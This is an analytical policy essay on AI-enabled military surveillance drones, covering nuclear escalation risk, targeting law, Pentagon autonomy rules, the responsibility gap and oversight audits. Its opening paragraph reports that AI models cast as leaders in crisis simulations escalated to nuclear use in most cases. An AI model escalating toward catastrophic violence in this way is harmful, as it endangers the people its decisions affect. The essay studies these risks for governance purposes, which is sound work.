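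Newer experiments put AI models in the role of leaders, which is a different job from surveillance. Computer Weekly reports that 95 per cent of crises in a 2026 simulation involved nuclear escalation. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* explains that the designer sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose choice had been changed. The opponent saw the action but did not know it was an accident, much as a neighbouring country might see a drone without knowing it had strayed. By contrast, in an earlier exercise about Taiwan, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team escalated while the AI team played defensively. How aggressive an AI model is seems to depend heavily on the model and the exercise.

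### Tracking nuclear forces

Nuclear powers put missiles on lorries and submarines so that enough would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 20 mobile launchers, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 20 would be about one in a million. That would rise to 12 per cent if the chance for each launcher were 90 per cent, and to 36 per cent if it were 95 per cent. An attacker would therefore need extremely good surveillance to be confident of escaping retaliation.

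A country doesn't know how well an attacker can track its launchers, and may assume the worst. Experts RAND convened in 2018 warned that faster analysis and more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss whether future AI could raise the same fear about submarines by making the oceans "transparent".

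A drone that decides for itself what to follow could cause this fear by accident. While searching for air-defence radars, it might start tracking a large military lorry that the other side knows is a nuclear launcher. The other side may see this as preparation for a first strike, even if the drone's owner considers it a minor mistake. Keeping the drone out of areas where nuclear launchers operate would be safer than relying on it to recognise them.

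A country that fears losing its missiles might prepare to launch as soon as it receives a warning, which would make false warnings more dangerous. It might also automate part of its response. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion and could not reach the leadership.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In another, AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected such an attack. The members put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. They were slightly more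 reluctant to defy the automated threat, by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points.

The incentive to automate therefore looks small if the aim is to influence politicians. The danger is that, under the threat in the experiment, Russian software could mistake a surveillance drone for a strike aircraft and trigger a nuclear launch.

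### How surveillance can calm a crisis

Governments often prepare for the worst because they cannot see what an opponent is doing. Lin-Greenberg describes a theory of "deterrence by detection", in which constant drone surveillance exposes preparations for an attack, so the attacker loses the advantage of surprise and the defender has time to move its forces. Surveillance can also reassure a government that a military exercise is not preparation for an attack, or help inspectors check compliance with an arms-control treaty.

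Drones also carry no pilot whose death or capture would create pressure to retaliate. In 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, and a summit between the American and Soviet leaders collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very probably have continued if the aircraft had been a drone, because both governments could have ignored the incident. He also warns that leaders may take more risks when they expect a confrontation involving drones to have few consequences.

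These are strong arguments for surveillance but weaker ones for letting the aircraft decide alone, because a remotely piloted drone also keeps the pilot out of danger. Autonomy adds to the reassurance mainly by letting the aircraft keep watching after its communications link fails, but nobody can then call it back from a border. The benefit also depends on the target, because watching tank depots makes a surprise invasion harder, while tracking every missile launcher could make a surprise nuclear attack easier.

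In a study for the US Air Force, RAND researchers found that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails. They saw the greatest risk in several technologies acting together. Precise tracking, fast missiles and automated warning would be one such combination.

### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this a valuable first step. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution demanding human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry their communications, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Russia, Britain, France,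 Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

The American and Chinese pledge concerns the decision to use a weapon, but it sets no standards for the warning data a leader would base that decision on. The UN resolution is broader, and one could read it to include early warning, but it does not specify what a person must be able to see to exercise "oversight".

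This gap is serious because software already handles much of the warning process. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI summary would still have kept the pledge. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing American systems detect and track possible launches with partly automated technology, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present the information. Experts have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

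A stronger pledge would cover attack warnings as well as launches. It could require the system to show officers what each sensor detected, including the number of missiles, and to report an attack only after a different type of sensor confirms it. Other governments would find it hard to verify that a country follows these rules, but a nuclear power has good reason to adopt them alone, since its own false alarms could lead it into a nuclear war.

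## Legal duties, responsibility and official oversight

The nuclear pledges cover the order to launch but not the warning that prompts it. The law on conventional weapons has a similar gap, since it places detailed duties on people who attack but very few on people or machines that only watch.

### What an attacker has to find out first

The main rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and may attack only military targets. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must assume that they are. The attack must stop if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

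Armed forces depend on surveillance to meet these duties, and better surveillance makes the duties more demanding. An artillery officer who cannot see the target may have to rely on someone else's report. But if a drone is overhead and the guns can wait five minutes, another look is feasible and the officer ought to take it.

A planning program may stop looking before it has met this duty. In the photography example, another look had no value once it could no longer change the aircraft's choice. The legal duty depends on whether another look was feasible, regardless of its value in points. An armed force could build this duty into the software as a fixed condition, for example by barring the drone from proposing a target unless it has looked at the surroundings within the past ten minutes.

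Following a vehicle is not an attack, so the drone broke none of these rules when it followed vehicles that were up to 57 per cent likely to be civilian. An officer who fired on a vehicle that likely to be civilian would almost certainly break them, although the treaty doesn't specify how much doubt rules out an attack.

The treaty also requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. This duty arguably covers a surveillance flight that supplies a target list, but it is too general for an engineer to derive an acceptable error rate from it.

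### Whether a sensor counts as a weapon

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define the three terms. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which a Harvard research programme produced with outside experts, limits "means of warfare" to weapons, weapon systems and platforms used for attack.

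By that definition, a drone that photographs bridges for analysts needs no review. A drone that sends coordinates straight to a gun crew is harder to exclude, since the crew could not attack the target without it. A reasonable test is whether anyone will fire on the system's output without checking it independently. The same drone might then need a review in one network but not in another, and reviewers would have to examine the connection as well as the aircraft. The drawback is that soldiers can connect a drone to a new network in an afternoon, while a legal review takes much longer.

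### What the American directive covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is one of the three both times. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, operators can understand its controls, and lawyers have completed a review.

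Many weapons don't need the senior approvals. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed drones by firing at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The separate legal review requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons.

The directive does not apply to unarmed surveillance craft. It excludes "unarmed platforms", whether they have a crew or a remote operator, and "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous". Another clause excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

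Engineers could install the same recognition program on two drones that fly together, only one of which is armed. The directive would require realistic tests against an opponent who uses countermeasures, and data sources that staff can audit, for the armed drone only, even if the unarmed drone finds the targets for both. The Pentagon's ordinary rules for testing equipment may still apply to the unarmed drone, but the special safeguards for autonomy do not.

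It is less clear whether the directive covers software such as Maven. Maven isn't a platform, so it falls outside the directive only if it is not a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with "all related equipment", which could be stretched to include the software that proposes their targets. CSIS argues for treating software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap, but a careless definition could also cover every map display at a headquarters. It would be more practical to cover software that labels, ranks or nominates potential targets.

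The directive's definition of failure also fits surveillance mistakes poorly. Its guidelines aim to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. If an officer fires at a particular car because a drone wrongly labelled it military, the officer did intend to hit that car, so on a literal reading the strike is not an unintended engagement.

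### Approving software that will change

A review approves a system as it is at the time of the review. If an aircraft only replans during a mission, the approval remains meaningful because the software hasn't changed. Reviewers can inspect its list of threats, thresholds and fixed limits, then run it through thousands of simulated missions. They won't have seen every route it might take, but they will have examined the rule it uses to select one. An aircraft that learns in flight changes that rule after the review, so reviewers could approve it only if a separate program that cannot learn enforced the limits.

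Systems most often change through updates between missions. The Department of Defense's directive requires enough testing after later changes to a weapon to show that its critical safety features have not deteriorated. If a change creates a new operating state, testers must examine how the system behaves in it. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the original approval.

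This is a sensible list, but the directive does not define "substantially". In Ukraine, where countermeasures change within weeks, a strict reading would require senior officials to review the same drone all year, while a loose one might never require a second review. After fifty small updates, a recognition program may also behave quite differently from the one the officials approved. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one they approved, rather than with the version before it.

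Testing takes time that an army at war may not want to spend. To be 95 per cent confident that a new version makes a dangerous error on fewer than 1 per cent of flights, testers need about 300 flights in a row without that error. West and colleagues wanted the Australian Army to produce, check and install updates within 72 hours. Making 300 one-hour flights would keep five aircraft in the air for 60 of those hours. Showing an error rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 flights. Simulation is much faster, but it covers only the conditions its designers included.

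An armed force could set different deadlines for checking different changes to a drone. A new radio setting might need only a day of checks. A new image-recognition model that affects which vehicles the drone labels as military should be checked for longer, even if the old model is performing badly. In the meantime, the drone can send pictures without labels.

The Pentagon's general testing rules are not well suited to frequent updates. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that these rules omitted iterative testing and continuing feedback from users. Both can show whether an update has made a system worse. The GAO made 13 recommendations, which concern weapons.

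### The update due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days, from 5 June to 3 September, for updating the directive. There is no public sign of a new version, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest available. The Pentagon may have updated the directive without telling the public, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. A law passed in 2023 requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

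Just Security gives an example of what an update should settle. Reconnaissance aircraft find a formation of enemy tanks, and a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack it. When the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered. Under the present definitions, it isn't clear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully.

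The age of the sighting matters because a tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. At the rate reported for Maven in Ukraine, a search of that area would produce more than 3,000 false detections. The drones would be attacking vehicles that only resembled the ones somebody had seen and the commander had approved as targets. A time limit on each approval would help, since the drones would need new approval once the sighting was too old.

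### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". In 2007 Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, used a similar argument against autonomous weapons. Together, their arguments run as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Once a machine learns or chooses for itself, its designers and commanders can no longer do so.
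3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless.
4. A war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The first premise is too strict, because people regularly answer for risks they could foresee only in general. If a commander knows that 1 per cent of the vehicles a type of drone follows are civilian, and the drones follow 1,000 vehicles, the commander should expect them to follow about ten civilian vehicles by mistake, without knowing which ones.

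The second premise is truer of some machines than others. Engineers can predict a planner with a fixed list of threats fairly well, and a neural network over unfamiliar ground much less well. But people can be at fault for not knowing how a system will behave. If nobody tested the network on that sort of ground, whoever sent it there is responsible for that decision. The main reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that designers, commanders and states chose to use a system with known limits, so they remain responsible for it.

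The reply is right about answerability but weaker on punishment. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, and an engineer who was careless about training pictures had neither. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but a drone can't commit a crime. States are easier to hold responsible in principle. Under the 1977 treaty, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. In practice, the state often investigates itself, and the families of the dead rarely have a court that will hear them.

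As for the fourth premise, soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, and most people don't conclude that armies should stop using soldiers. Sparrow could answer that a court can at least question a soldier to find out whether the mistake was honest. That is a good argument for requiring records and named decision-makers, but a weaker one for a complete ban. It is weaker still for banning unarmed drones, because a person may be able to catch a drone's mistake before it leads to anyone's death.

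### A wrongly followed car

Suppose an unarmed drone loses its link and spends 20 minutes following a family's car that its software has mistaken for an enemy officer's. When the link returns, the drone sends the car's position and the label "military, 90 per cent". An officer in another unit orders artillery to fire, and two people in the car die. If the force were American, Directive 3000.09 would not have required a review of the drone's software, because no autonomous weapon was involved.

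| Who | What their responsibility depends on |
|---|---|
| Officer who ordered the fire | Whether they could have checked the label in the time available |
| Commander who launched the drone | Whether they knew how likely the drone was to follow civilians |
| Designers of the software | Whether they tested it on such roads and disclosed its limits |
| Staff who connected the drone to the artillery | Whether the message included a picture |
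| The state | Whether its forces broke the law, even if no individual is guilty |

The officer has the clearest legal duty. If the label came with a picture and the officer had ten minutes to study it, the officer bears most of the blame. If the message contained only coordinates and a percentage, the staff who approved that format share the blame because they made a proper check impossible, but the officer should still have asked why there was no picture.

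The pursuit itself could mislead the officer, since a car that a military drone has followed for 20 minutes looks suspicious. The headquarters map could also seem to confirm that the car is a military vehicle, when it shows one there only because the drone added the entry. A map that showed the source of each entry would prevent this mistake.

Everyone may have acted reasonably. The software passed good tests, the picture was ambiguous, and the officer had seconds to stop what looked like an imminent attack. If so, nobody deserves punishment, just as nobody might if a human scout had made the same error. The state could still explain what happened, compensate the family and change the software. For that, investigators need the drone's log and the names of the people who chose its settings.

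Britain has tried to name responsible people in advance. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how each of the ministry's component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure the organisation has processes for applying the ministry's ethical principles. The role covers AI-enabled systems in general, so it should include the drone in the example. But because these officers answer for procedures, their appointment would not by itself identify who was responsible for the wrong label.

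### What the auditors found

The Pentagon also has AI principles that apply across the department, including to systems used only for surveillance. It adopted ethical principles in 2020, added six "Responsible AI" tenets in 2021 and set out 64 lines of work in 2022. The stated aim is to make AI trustworthy enough for people to adopt it quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how well the department was applying these principles and cited Maven's work on images and video as an example of its AI.

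The auditors asked officials at 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included software for recognising targets and processing surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an article from the American broadcaster NPR. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although the tenets encourage this.

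Six of the 10 had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Finding risks is part of the job, so the four who had found none may deserve more attention than the six, unless their projects were too new or too simple to have any. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. A recognition program's accuracy can fall sharply in new terrain while its confidence scores stay high, and without monitoring nobody may notice until someone acts on a wrong label.

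The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine of the 10 organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. The GAO warned that 10 projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds two complaints from the survey. The Marine Corps could not get the Responsible AI tools on its classified networks, and the Air Force found that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. The first complaint matters a good deal here because much surveillance software would run on classified networks.

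The office in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The services and agencies carry out most of the work themselves, but they would ask these three people for help. If the three had to examine all 378 projects in a year, each project would get about two working days of one person's time. Of the 64 lines of work, 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

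The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the office's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

Even a full staff would have limited power. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were set out in a memo, not a department instruction. The American rules that cover surveillance software are therefore mostly the weaker ones. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That judgement might be defensible for a drone's route, but it is much harder to defend for a program that labels people or vehicles for attack.

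### Congress and the new command

The GAO carried out its study because a Senate report on the fiscal year 2025 defence bill called for one. In September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly concerned about agencies putting rapid adoption of AI ahead of governance, according to Military Times. The GAO has also urged Congress to require the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to define which organisations are responsible for what. These efforts could cover systems used only for surveillance, whereas a 2024 law requiring annual reports on autonomous weapons until 2029 covers only lethal ones.

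Congress will soon have another opportunity for oversight. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that gives the Pentagon until the end of December to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress, until 7 January to nominate a commander and until 1 October 2027 to have the command partly working.

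The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which is broad enough to include unarmed scouts. The mission statement doesn't mention testing or legal review. The omission proves little because the memo is only a page long, but a headquarters that commanders judge by how fast it delivers drones will have reasons to treat reviews as delays. Someone outside the headquarters should have the authority to halt a system that fails its tests.

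A new command of this kind needs legislation, so Congress could add such a condition and extend it to unarmed systems that nominate targets. But according to the memo, if Congress passes no law, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. Congress might therefore lose much of its influence by waiting.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. Just Security notes that the UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but disagreements over definitions helped prevent one. Most recently, states including Britain agreed by consensus to prepare a new instrument on these weapons, which commits governments to work on a text but does not ban anything yet.

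The talks concern weapons, so they do not cover a drone that only watches, but they might cover one connected to a weapon. Draft text from 2025 described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Under this definition, an unarmed drone could be part of such a weapon if its detections automatically fired a gun. It probably would not be if an officer had to press a button to approve each shot, even if the officer could not check the detection.

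Negotiators could deal with this by setting out what the operator must be able to see. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but can't tell from a drone's exterior what its messages contain. Armed forces could still write a shared rule into their own procedures, and allies could ask about it before they exchange target data.

### Limits on watching civilians

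Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is one of the few that directly concern surveillance. In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of people in the United States. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and on 13 October Anthropic asked a full appeals court to rehear its challenge to that label, Bot Mutiny reports. The Pentagon's January AI strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, according to the GAO.

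The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Governments answer to voters and courts in a way that suppliers don't, and a commander can't plan an operation around a contract that a company might reinterpret partway through. But a promise to do only what is lawful offers little protection where the law restricts little, as with surveillance, so a supplier's terms may be one of the few limits that exist. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would stop a drone from following a family's car in another country, because the company's objection was to domestic surveillance.

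The presidential memorandum of June requires national security agencies to use AI in line with Americans' civil liberties and privacy, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for this. These duties apply whether or not the system carries a weapon. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, dismissed them as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Even if agencies follow them carefully, the duties protect Americans and don't cover most of the people military drones watch.

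People under surveillance have some protection under human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, but the United States maintains that the covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. The law of armed conflict contains no general ban on watching civilians. Such a ban would be a mistake, because an attacker often has to watch civilians to spare them.

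Limits on what an armed force does with the recordings would be more useful. The force could forbid staff to feed the movements of people whom the drone has classed as civilian into software that scores suspects, and delete the recordings after a set period. But investigators may need the same recordings to find out why somebody fired on a car, so the force could move them after 30 days to an archive that only investigators can open.
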